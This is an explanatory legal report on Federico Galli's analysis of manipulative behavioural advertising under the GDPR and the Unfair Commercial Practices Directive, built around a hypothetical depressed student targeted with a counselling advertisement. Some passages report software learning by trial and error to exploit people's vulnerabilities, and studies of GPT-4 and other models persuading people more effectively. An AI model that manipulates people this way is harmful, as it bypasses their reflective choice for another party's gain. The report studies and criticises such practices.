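# Federico Galli on Manipulative Behavioural Advertising under the GDPR and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

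## What did Galli ask, and how can behavioural advertising manipulate people?

Online behavioural advertising uses data about what a person does online to choose which advertisements to show them. Data protection authorities in the European Union issued a joint opinion on it in 2010, and lawyers have argued since then about which body of law should restrain it when persuasion becomes manipulation. Federico Galli, an Italian legal scholar, took up that question in a book chapter he wrote while he was a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Bologna and in computer science at the University of Luxembourg.

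In *Online Behavioural Advertising and Unfair Manipulation Between the GDPR and the UCPD*, Galli (2021) asks whether, how and how far two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), protect people's capacity to decide for themselves against subtle, data-driven advertising. The chapter is on pages 109–135 of Ebers and Cantero Gamito's *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*, which was published electronically in October 2020 with a 2021 copyright date.

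In their introduction to *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*, Cantero Gamito and Ebers (2020) report that, on Galli's analysis, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive appears to be the most suitable instrument for dealing with behavioural advertising. They add that he wants the directive's approach to consumer policy re-examined, especially its "average consumer", the reasonably well-informed and careful person courts normally use as the standard for judging a practice. He thinks behavioural economics should inform the revision.

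Everything attributed here to the chapter itself comes from the abstract and that introduction. The more detailed arguments come from two works Galli wrote around the same time, a 2020 article on consumer manipulation and his doctoral thesis, Galli (2021), *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading*. The thesis acknowledgements mention the chapter as his first book chapter.

### How behavioural advertising works

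*Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024) defines behavioural advertising by three features: it targets individual consumers, relies on observed behaviour, and involves observing or targeting them online. Contextual advertising lacks the second feature. A person in the Netherlands who reads an English-language blog about running on a rainy afternoon may see an advertisement for waterproof running shoes, but so may anyone else who opens that page in that weather. With behavioural advertising, the shoes can appear on a news site the next day because of what that reader did earlier.

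Behavioural advertising starts with tracking. Websites and apps record searches, pages opened, posts and likes, location, and sometimes cursor movements and keystrokes. Identifiers such as cookies (small files stored in the browser) let a company recognise the same device on different sites.

The next step is profiling, in which software uses the record to infer things that the person never stated. The company finds a pattern in a small group whose trait is known, then applies it to everybody. Zardiashvili gives the example of the American retailer Target, which made headlines in 2012. Some customers had told Target that they were pregnant. Target analysed their purchases, built a "pregnancy prediction" score from the pattern, and sent related offers to other customers whose purchases looked similar.

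The company sorts the resulting profiles into audiences that advertisers can select. Some are familiar groups, such as new parents, while others combine attributes that no one would recognise as defining a group. Galli imagines an audience of overweight men of a certain age who live in poorer districts, smoke and drive a used car. Its members would not know they belonged to it, and an analyst might be unable to explain why the grouping is useful.

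An auction often decides which advertisement a visitor sees. While the page loads, the site offers the empty space along with some information about the visitor, and software bids for advertisers within a fraction of a second. If a click is worth *v* to an advertiser, and this visitor will click with estimated probability *p*, showing the advertisement is worth *p* × *v*. If a click is worth €2 and the probability is 0.5 per cent, showing the advertisement is worth one cent. A different picture or slogan that doubles the probability doubles the value to two cents, whether the visitor responds because the product suits them or because it caught them at a weak moment.

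The winning advertisement then appears. Whether or not the visitor clicks, the model uses the outcome in its next estimate of *p*.

### The two laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It aims to protect individuals when others use their personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It protects people as "data subjects", whether or not they are buying anything. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use the data. Galli examined the limits of consent as a safeguard in later work. Independent supervisory authorities in each member state enforce the regulation and can impose fines, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

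The UCPD dates from 2005 and governs how traders treat consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It protects consumers' economic interests, above all their ability to make informed and free choices in the market. It also protects fair competition. Galli (2020) explains in *AI and consumer manipulation* that a trader who wins customers by manipulation takes business from competitors who follow the rules, so unfair practices distort the market as well as the individual purchase. Member states had to write the directive into national law and, within its field, generally may not set stricter standards. They also organise enforcement. In many countries a public authority enforces the directive, while in others competitors and consumer associations bring many of the cases.

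### Two threats to autonomy

In the chapter's abstract, Galli names two ways behavioural advertising threatens autonomy. First, it restricts the options presented to consumers, which he treats as intrinsic to the practice. Second, it is increasingly able to tailor messages to a person's psychological traits and vulnerabilities.

The first threat is greater with behavioural advertising than with a billboard, which also shows one product and leaves out the rest. Everyone who passes a billboard sees the same thing and can discuss it with others, but the target of a behavioural advertisement does not know what other people saw or which offers the software held back. Galli mentions price steering, where a shop shows different products to customers in different demographic groups and some of them end up with more expensive or worse choices. Consumers remain free to look elsewhere, but they are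 likely to consider fewer options, and another party chose those options by predicting their response.

The second threat concerns how the remaining option is presented to them. Here the same technique can help or harm. *Neutralizing online behavioural advertising*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, acknowledges that targeting can match advertisements to preferences more closely, but lists the exploitation of consumers' cognitive errors among its risks. A lawyer needs an account of manipulation to tell the harmful use from the helpful one.

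### What makes influence manipulative

Galli takes his definition of manipulation from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. As Galli reports it, a statement or action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and it means that an accurate advertisement can still manipulate. The definition leaves open how much engagement is "sufficient". Most disputes about advertising will be about that question, because music, colour and humour also bypass reflection.

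The definition draws on a distinction, familiar from Daniel Kahneman's work, between System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Fast thinking serves people well much of the time, but it is prone to predictable errors. People give too much weight to rewards that are close in time, rely too heavily on the first figure they hear, and draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on how they are presented. On Galli's reading of Sunstein, a manipulator targets System 1 and keeps System 2 from engaging.

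Manipulation is not necessarily wrong. Galli counts graphic warnings on cigarette packets as manipulation in this sense, and a smoker who wants to quit may be glad of them. Someone who thinks dignity requires treating people as reasoning agents will still object, while someone who cares only about welfare will ask whether the person ends up better off by their own standards. According to Sunstein, manipulation is worse the more self-interested the manipulator's motives are and the more successfully it bypasses deliberation. Both points should trouble even someone who cares only about welfare.

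Galli asks what happens when the interests of company and consumer diverge, so that the first consideration does not condemn all commercial targeting merely because companies always seek profit. If the software shows an eye-catching advertisement for something the consumer really wants, both gain. If it must choose between a free video and a paid one, and picks the paid one because the expected revenue is higher, it serves the company at the consumer's expense. An outsider sees only the advertisement and cannot easily tell which case it belongs to.

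Galli argues in the thesis that competition can reward manipulation, drawing on the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Where exploiting people's weaknesses is profitable, a firm that declines to do it falls behind. This answers a standard objection to any legal intervention here, that consumers who feel cheated will leave and manipulative firms will lose out. Galli adds that targeted advertising makes this correction even weaker, because rivals cannot see how a competitor approached a customer and may never learn that they lost one. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show that manipulation is common, only that competition can't be relied on to prevent it.

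### Prediction and feedback

The 2020 article describes two ways in which machine learning raises the risk of manipulation. The first is prediction, which companies have long used to estimate what customers will want next. Galli cites studies that go further and infer personality from social media profiles, blogs and word choice. They usually measure it by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other studies estimate passing states, such as mood, stress or attention, from text, speech or video. A business can use such estimates to choose an advertisement, lay out a page, or set a price or even the terms of a contract.

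A trait such as risk aversion may leave a person exposed to one kind of pitch for years, while a seller can exploit a mood only while it lasts. In the thesis, Galli quotes a patent for "Emotional Targeting", a method that infers users' emotional states from their online behaviour and picks advertisements to suit. The patent shows that someone thought the idea valuable, but not that the method worked.

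Galli gives good reason to doubt that these readings are accurate. He relies on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that emotions have no fixed outward expression, and notes that a smile may express pleasure, embarrassment or mere politeness. But an advertiser can profit from software built on a poor theory of emotion if the people it labels "sad" buy more after seeing a certain message, whatever they actually felt.

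The second way is the feedback loop, which Galli thinks changes the nature of manipulation and not only its amount. Suppose a company wants a consumer to click on an advertisement. Its software uses data about the consumer to estimate how likely they are to click on each of several versions. The estimate may take account of price, colour, font, wording and time of day. The software shows one version, records the response, adjusts its estimates and tries again. Engineers call the general method reinforcement learning. The designer sets a goal and a reward, and the program finds by trial and error which actions earn the reward.

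The company therefore needs no prior knowledge of the consumer's weaknesses, because repeated trials can find them. By varying the message and watching the result, it can also learn which message causes the click, not just which messages correlate with clicks. No employee has to intend to exploit a bias, or even know that the program has found one.

Galli concludes from this that manipulation becomes "behavioural engineering", in which companies can reliably produce the behaviour they select. This is too strong, because a system can learn which of ten advertisements works best even if nearly everyone ignores all ten. Evidence is needed to establish how much power the loop gives companies.

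### Does psychological targeting work?

The best-known test dates from 2017, when Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues ran three field experiments on Facebook. Galli describes the design of one. The researchers had a database that paired the Facebook likes of millions of users with their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They computed the average personality of the people who had clicked each like, then picked the likes with the most extreme averages. People who liked "Computers", for instance, were introverted on average, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" were extraverted. An advertiser could use these likes to reach a mostly introverted or mostly extraverted audience without testing anyone.

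Each audience saw two kinds of advertisement for a British beauty retailer. The extraverted version showed a young woman dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". The introverted version showed a woman at her mirror, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Sales were higher when the advertisement matched the audience. Across the three experiments, which reached more than 3.5 million people, matched advertisements drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

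Those figures are relative, and the absolute numbers are small. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people, of whom roughly one in 300 clicked. It produced 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. A 50 per cent gain on so small a base can matter a great deal to a retailer, but it is far from controlling anyone's behaviour.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018, which was that Facebook had not assigned users to advertisements at random. Advertisers specify an audience, and Facebook's software then chooses who in it sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the dancing woman may therefore have differed from those who saw the mirror, and this may explain some of the gap in sales. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection leaves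 the size of the effect uncertain but does not show that there was none. The automatic selection is also a feedback loop of the kind Galli describes, and an advertiser, unlike a scientist, has no need to separate its effect from that of the slogan.

More recent experiments use language models that adapt their arguments to the person. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts it had no statistically reliable advantage. But in a much larger study that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that training a model to persuade, or instructing it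 well, raised its persuasiveness far more than personalisation did. Both studies measured political opinions after a conversation, so their results apply only loosely to purchases prompted by an advertisement. Together with the Facebook experiments, they give reason to believe that tailoring can shift some decisions, usually by a modest amount, but not to assume that it does so in any given case.

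### The student and the counselling course

This report will test both laws on a slightly fuller version of a hypothetical case from Galli's thesis. A system analyses activity on a social network and finds that, among young students, certain patterns of interaction correlate with a depressive state. When one student's activity fits the pattern, the system shows that student an advertisement for a paid online course of psychological counselling, and the student buys it.

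Suppose also that the course exists and that everything in the advertisement, including the price, is accurate. The student has not told the network or the advertiser about feeling low, and does not know why the advertisement appeared. The system targeted the student automatically, using a correlation found in other people's data. The student may be depressed, or may only resemble depressed students in the data. Counselling might help, and the student might have looked for it anyway.

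## Does data protection law stop manipulative advertising?

The GDPR protects the student only if the network used personal data, and it almost certainly did. Information linked to an online identifier can be personal data even without a name. The network identified which account fitted the pattern and sent the advertisement to it.

A finding that certain interactions go with depression among students does not identify anyone, and companies may derive it from anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover. Galli regards this as a serious weakness, since marketers want to know how a group will behave and rarely need its members' names. The weakness matters less in this case because the network has to apply the pattern to one account to reach the student, which again involves using personal data.

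### Which legal basis?

Article 6 lists six legal bases for using personal data. Three could support advertising: the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with that person, and a legitimate interest of the company that the person's interests do not override. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has relied on each in turn.

When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta treated personalised advertising as part of the service it owed users by contract. In January 2023 the Irish data protection authority rejected that argument and fined Meta €390 million. It was following a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities. Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interest that April. Three months later the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on both arguments in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*.

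The case began in 2019, when the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, forbade Facebook to combine data from other websites and apps with users' accounts without their consent. To decide whether the contract with users could justify the processing, the judges asked whether it was objectively indispensable to the service the user had signed up for. They reasoned that personalisation may be useful, but a social network can do without it. On legitimate interest, they held that users of a free network cannot reasonably expect it to personalise advertising from their data without asking them. Galli, Lagioia and Sartor (2022) had already reached much the same result in *Consent to Targeted Advertising*, based on the authorities' earlier opinions.

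The student's network therefore needs consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box does not count. Galli and his co-authors observe that consent to targeted advertising is rarely specific. Companies ask people to accept "commercial purposes" or "personalised content", and often don't let them accept the service's own advertising but refuse to let others use their data. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads tracking cookies on a device.

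### Is a guess about depression health data?

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A person must make an express statement to give explicit consent, for instance by filling in an electronic form.

The network would have a weak defence if it argued that it holds only a guess, which may be wrong, and not a diagnosis. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the judges held that the prohibition applies where processing allows sensitive information to be revealed, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. The case concerned visits to websites on sensitive subjects, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to patterns of interaction on a network, but that is a small extension. A student who merely resembles depressed students would then get the same protection as one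 who is depressed.

The rule is harder to apply to the feedback loops Galli describes. Software that learns by trial and error may come to target certain accounts late at night, because an advertisement works on them then, without producing a label such as "depressive". The software's owner could then profit from the student's state while holding no data that plainly reveals it.

The advertisement would be unlawful on a social network even with explicit consent, because since February 2024 the Digital Services Act has barred online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data.

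### What the student can find out and refuse

Articles 13 and 14 require the network to tell the student who is using the data, for what purposes and on what legal basis. Article 15 lets the student ask for a copy of the data, and the authorities' 2018 guidelines on profiling extend this right to the profile and the segments in which the company has placed the student. But the student must think to ask, since the GDPR does not require a notice beside the advertisement explaining that it appeared because the student seemed depressed.

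Article 21 gives people a stronger right. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop, even if it believes its own interests outweigh theirs. This comes too late for the student, who has already bought the course. An objection also ends the profiling behind useful advertisements, and the student must object to each company separately.

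Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An advertisement has no legal effect, so the dispute is over whether it affects people significantly enough. According to the 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising does not usually reach that level. The authorities give the example of a fashion shop advertising to women of a certain age around Brussels, and contrast it with the case of someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and falls further into debt.

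Galli and his co-authors set out the four factors in the guidelines: how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. The student has a good argument on vulnerabilities and a fair one on expectations and wishes. But one advertisement for a genuine course is far less serious than a spiral of debt, and a court might hesitate to call its effect significant. If the court did find it significant, the network would in practice need explicit consent.

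### Why consent may fail to protect autonomy

Most of these rules depend on consent, and Galli and his co-authors doubt that consent is an adequate safeguard. In *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor, Lagioia and Galli (2021) conclude that businesses can get most users, in most situations, to accept any data processing for advertising.

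One problem is that people cannot know what they are agreeing to. The student supplied posts and clicks, and the network later inferred the depressive state from them. Companies also combine data from many sources and keep changing their software, so even an expert could not predict every use. Reading privacy policies would help only a little, and hardly anyone has the time. Galli and colleagues cite one estimate that reading the policies of every website a person visits would take eight hours a day for 76 days a year.

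People are also asked for consent when they want to open a page, so the benefit of agreeing is immediate while the risks are remote and vague. Researchers have long described a "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy and then give it away. A simpler explanation, given in the 2022 article, is that people who face endless requests save effort by always agreeing unless they see a danger of serious harm. Companies can encourage this habit with "dark patterns", designs that steer users towards a choice, for example by making refusal slower than acceptance. Such consent screens influence people in the same way as manipulative advertisements.

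Better information would not correct the imbalance of power. If refusing means losing access to a service that everyone else uses, even a person who fully understands the terms will accept them. Users are too scattered to bargain together. Some users' consent also affects the rest. The network found its pattern in other students' data, and could still have applied it to this student's account even if this student had contributed nothing to the research.

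There is still a serious case for consent, because people differ in how much they mind tracking, and some like personalised suggestions. A law that lets each person decide respects the capacity for reflective choice that manipulation bypasses. Sartor and colleagues themselves call the ability to consent a key aspect of individual autonomy.

Some of the failure may also come from badly designed consent requests. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested different consent banners on 40 people and found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A year later Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask one plain question before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. So users can control tracking when the question is short and refusing is easy. This is a better argument for relying on consent to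 tracking than for relying on consent to what happened to the student. Companies do not ask people whether advertisers may target them based on a guess about their mental health, and few people would agree if they did.

### Better consent, or less of it

Galli and colleagues would start by improving consent. Websites would offer an easy "no data collection" button, possibly preselected, and remember the answer. Standard buttons would cover other choices, such as refusing third-party tracking or the sale of data, so that software could answer on the user's behalf. Companies would have to explain the risks as well as the benefits. They would also have to tell people how they would be classified, which would have helped the student most.

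They also propose making consent legally ineffective in some situations. These could include political advertising where people give their data in exchange for some benefit, operations that users cannot realistically control, such as real-time auctions, and services with a monopoly or near-monopoly. The broadest version of the proposal would cover every case where a company requires unnecessary data as a condition of using a service. Article 7(4) of the GDPR already casts doubt on such consent, and this version would make it always invalid.

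The obvious objection is paternalism. The article responds with a comparison to the minimum wage, which forbids some agreements between workers and employers but can leave workers better off, because without it they would have to accept worse terms. The comparison is persuasive for dominant networks and less so for a small website with many rivals. The article concedes that newspapers and other small publishers might lose revenue, but notes that they could still sell contextual advertising and that people who want behavioural advertising could ask for it.

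### Pay or consent

The dispute over paying for privacy grew out of the phrase "if necessary for an appropriate fee" in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The judges held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, although its dominance makes valid consent harder to establish. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, for which it may charge such a fee.

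In November 2023 Meta gave its European users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web. One argument in Meta's defence is that a social network needs income and people have no right to use one for free. Critics replied that the fee puts a price on a fundamental right. Galli and his co-authors had already warned that when data can serve as payment, people with little money are the easiest to induce to give up their data.

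The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in April 2024. It concluded that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options, and that they should consider offering a free version without behavioural advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same model under another law, the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025 Meta committed to offering users a free option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. A third option makes refusal more realistic, and the student might well have chosen it.

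### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the proposed cookie rules would let people refuse with one click and make the website wait six months before asking again. People could also give or refuse consent through a machine-readable signal, such as a browser setting. This is close to the standard choices that Galli and his co-authors wanted.

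Other ideas, by contrast, would weaken data protection. Digital Watch, in *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, described a draft that limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" matters such as health. This would have removed the special protection for the guess about the student's depression, but the Commission left the change out of its published proposal. It did propose rewriting Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer start from a prohibition. In March 2026, EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first compromise text had removed several of the changes the network considered most dangerous.

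The member states agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they rejected the browser setting, which Germany and France had opposed for fear of harming European business. They prefer to keep the ePrivacy rules and lengthen the list of cookies that need no consent. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the list would cover cookies necessary to provide a service, measure audiences or secure a device. It does not include behavioural advertising, so the student's network would still need consent. The Council would also keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

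None of this is law yet. The European Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions would then negotiate. But Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that talks in the Parliament had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

### Lawful data and manipulative messages

The Digital Services Act aside, the network could do everything right by plainly asking the student for permission to estimate their moods and choose advertisements accordingly, and getting their explicit agreement. Late one night, it could then show the student the counselling course under the line "You can't get through this alone", and the student could buy it. The GDPR has no test of whether that line distorted the student's decision.

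Galli and colleagues distinguish consent to the use of data from consent to a purchase. The GDPR sets conditions for consent to data use, whereas a manipulative advertisement interferes with the decision to buy. A company can therefore break the GDPR without manipulating anyone, for instance by profiling the student unlawfully and then showing a sober, useful advertisement. Placing the late-night line on a page about exam stress would be manipulative, but it would not break the GDPR if it used no personal data.

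A defender of the GDPR can reply that this overlooks the regulation's general principles. Article 5 requires companies to process data fairly, and those that don't can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board said that fair processing must not be unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading, and that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. Targeting the student because of an inferred depression could well be unfair in this sense.

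The fairness principle could cover some manipulation, as the reply says, but authorities would have to develop it much further. Two prominent cases concerned the way companies presented choices about data. In the decision behind the 2023 fines on Meta, the Board found that the company had treated users unfairly by misleading them about its legal basis for processing their data. Later that year, the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly for steering children towards public settings. Neither case required authorities to decide when an advertisement exploits people rather than persuades them, or whether a person would have bought the product anyway.

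Purpose limitation, also in Article 5, helps less. A company must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the network named personalised advertising as a purpose from the start, showing the student an advertisement is compatible with it. The requirement that purposes be legitimate could help more. In a 2013 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the data protection authorities said that a legitimate purpose must also comply with other laws, including consumer law. On that reading, the GDPR forbids using the student's data for manipulation if consumer law forbids the manipulation.

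## Does the law on unfair commercial practices stop it?

The UCPD looks better suited to the student's case because a court can ask whether the late-night message "You can't get through this alone" distorted the student's decision to buy, regardless of what data use the student agreed to.

Galli sees two further advantages in the directive. Its wording is vague enough for courts to apply it to techniques that hardly existed in 2005. It also covers practices that are likely to distort a decision, so nobody has to prove that the advertisement changed the student's mind. This standard suits software that works with probabilities. The network could be liable as well as the course provider. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Neutralizing online behavioural advertising* that a company counts as a trader if it auctions targeted advertising space and earns money from the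 targeting.

An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely telling people they have won a prize. None concerns inferred moods. Any other practice is unlawful only if it is misleading or aggressive, or if it breaches professional diligence and distorts consumers' decisions. National parliaments have little room to fill any gaps in these tests.

### An accurate advertisement

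Article 6 bans misleading actions, which can include giving accurate information if the overall presentation deceives. In *Teekanne*, a 2015 case on food labelling, the Court of Justice accepted that pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers on a box of fruit tea could mislead buyers, even though the ingredients list correctly showed that the tea contained neither.

The student's advertisement describes the course and its price accurately, but the late-night line may be misleading. Article 6 covers deception about the need for a service, and the network does not know whether the student can manage without counselling. The course provider would answer that the directive tolerates obvious exaggeration and that nobody takes such a slogan literally, but someone in low spirits at midnight may take it literally.

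Article 7 bans the omission of material information, meaning what the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The advertisement does not explain why it appeared. In his thesis, Galli argues that the way a company personalises its offers can be material. EU legislation from 2019 requires traders to tell consumers when software has personalised a price and to explain the main criteria behind the ranking of products in search results. Neither duty covers an advertisement the student never searched for. Galli also objects that such rules let companies go on influencing people as long as they disclose it. A notice explaining that the student seemed depressed would be informative, but it might also make the slogan more persuasive.

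### Does an advertisement apply pressure?

Article 8 bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. A single advertisement in a feed is hardly harassment or coercion. Undue influence is more likely to apply. It means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Laux and colleagues read Galli's chapter as arguing that behavioural advertising can breach the directive as an aggressive practice.

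The network probably has the necessary power, which Galli suggests can come from knowing far more than the consumer and controlling what the consumer sees. Under Article 9, courts must also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or other circumstance that it knew about and that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Depression could qualify, but the network has only a statistical guess that a student is depressed, and a student who merely resembles depressed students has suffered no such misfortune.

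Pressure is harder to show. In *Orange Polska* (2019), customers had to sign a telephone contract while a courier waited. The Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier also did something that made customers uncomfortable and confused their thinking, such as warning that any delay would mean worse terms. The legal scholars Eliza Mik and Anne-Lise Sibony doubt that the softer influence of software counts as pressure. Galli replies that the directive never defines pressure, and that in ordinary English the word can include strong persuasion.

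The dictionary meaning of "pressure" is too broad, because it would cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. The student has a better argument under *Orange Polska*. Telling people whom software has identified as feeling low that they cannot cope alone could well confuse their thinking, while a plain advertisement for the same course probably would not.

Galli also relies on a 2018 decision in which the Italian competition authority found that Facebook had exerted undue influence on users by preselecting data sharing with other companies and warning them that they would lose features if they switched it off. But an Italian administrative court annulled that part of the decision in 2020, so it is weak support.

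### Professional diligence

Article 5, the general clause, can prohibit a practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive. It applies when the practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour, or is likely to, and falls short of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect from a trader under honest market practice or good faith.

Galli complains that the concept of professional diligence has developed little since 2005. The advertising industry's own rules offer a starting point. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's code, marketers should not play on fear or exploit suffering without a justifiable reason. The code is voluntary, but a court could use it as evidence of honest market practice, which would weaken the network's position in the student's case. Jan Trzaskowski, a specialist in marketing law, would go further and expect traders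 not to use what they know about consumers in ways that harm them.

This approach could reach cases where nothing is wrong with the message itself. Galli imagines Alice, who is 18 and has spent the week reading about diets and depression. On Saturday evening, as she worries about what to wear to a bar, Facebook shows her a discounted leather jacket, and she spends her pocket money on it. The advertisement makes no emotional claim. Any fault lies in choosing to target Alice at that moment, and a court can assess whether the trader took proper care in making that choice.

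### Would the consumer have bought it anyway?

A court must also find, whichever ban it applies, that the practice was likely to make the consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The student's payment for a course is plainly a transactional decision, but it is less certain that a click is one. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the term covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Clicking through to an online shop is similar, but Galli doubts whether the term covers a click on sponsored content that merely makes a brand familiar.

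His more serious objection concerns the comparison with what the consumer would otherwise have done. He gives the example of Jane, who buys garden plants. Software has found that gardeners tend to buy beauty products on Friday afternoons, so it shows her an advertisement for organic cosmetics, and she spends €20. A judge cannot tell from the correlation whether the advertisement introduced her to something she likes or took advantage of a weak moment, because the correlation comes from data about other customers. The trader can even use the prediction as a defence, arguing that Jane is the sort of person who would have bought cosmetics anyway.

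Galli thinks the directive relies on an outdated assumption that consumers already have preferences and an unfair trader diverts them from these. Personalised marketing starts by predicting a consumer's preferences and arranges the options around them, so a judge has no choice made without the trader's influence to compare with the consumer's actual choice. He concludes that the test of material distortion is mostly meaningless for such marketing.

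This goes too far. Jane would not have bought the cosmetics that afternoon without the advertisement, but the same is true of any advertisement that works. It is more useful to compare the advertisement with one that makes the same offer without the suspect element. Suppose the network randomly picks two groups of 100,000 accounts that fit the depressive pattern. It shows the first group a plain advertisement for the course, and 400 people buy it. It shows the second group the late-night version, and 800 buy it. About half the purchases in the second group would not have happened with the plain version, although nobody can tell which ones. The directive requires only a likely effect, so such figures could be enough to show a changed decision. Advertisers routinely run tests of this kind.

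The sales figures would not show that the late-night version was unfair, because a clearer description of the course might also double sales. A practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour only if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and changes what they decide. A court would still have to explain why the slogan impaired that ability and a clearer description would not.

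A smaller problem is that Jane's case involves only €20. The directive is not meant to catch practices with a negligible impact, and Galli worries that courts will dismiss losses that are trivial for each person but large across millions. The directive's wording gives some protection against this, because "appreciably" refers to how much a practice impairs the consumer's ability to decide, not how much money they lose.

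### One standard for messages made for one person

Courts normally apply these tests to the average consumer. Galli objects that real people rely on mental shortcuts, and that companies can now estimate how far each person departs from careful reasoning. If each person receives the message most likely to work on them, the average consumer doesn't represent the people who receive any particular message.

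The directive partly addresses this. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, courts can consider its effect on the average member of that group, here a young student whose activity fits a depressive pattern. Another rule protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. It applies when the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. The network would find it hard to deny that the group was identifiable, because the network itself identified it. But "mental infirmity" poorly describes a student who is merely tired or lonely, and it is unclear whether the rule still applies if the slogan also works on other people.

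Galli's deeper criticism is that the interaction itself can make a person vulnerable. The American legal scholar Ryan Calo imagines a firm that counts the decisions a woman makes on her phone and sends its offer when she is most worn out. She belongs to no vulnerable group and might have refused the same offer in the morning. Galli therefore wants the law to intervene above all when a company uses what it knows about people to make them vulnerable.

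In the thesis, Galli goes further and treats all consumers as vulnerable online, though to different degrees. The political theorist Alyson Cole has criticised universal theories of this kind because calling everyone vulnerable no longer distinguishes the people who most need help. Allowing for degrees partly answers her criticism, but courts would have to work out how to measure how vulnerable a consumer is.

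Galli also discusses a checkout page whose software learns to show a moving button for expensive credit to people who type in a certain way. They type that way because they are drunk, but the software doesn't identify them as drunk and its owner doesn't know that they are.

For the most part, the directive does not require intent. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was a mistake and affected only one person. A company therefore cannot escape liability merely because its software chose the message or because only one consumer saw it. But two of the rules that best fit the student's case, on exploiting a misfortune and on vulnerable groups, do depend on what the trader knew or could foresee. A company could benefit from not checking what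 its software has learned, unless courts hold that it should have checked.

### A more realistic consumer

Galli wants behavioural economics to inform the average consumer test. A court would then give less weight to what a careful person ought to notice and more to how people respond to a default setting, a countdown or an offer at midnight. It could consult experiments, whereas under the directive's preamble the test is not a statistical one and judges must use their own judgement.

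Galli would also examine the process that produces individual advertisements. He discusses the DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 that Congress did not pass. It would have required large platforms to obtain informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural experiments, and to disclose, at least every 90 days, experiments aimed at increasing engagement or sales. Such rules would help regulate feedback loops, because a regulator could examine what a company was testing without having to find each person it had influenced.

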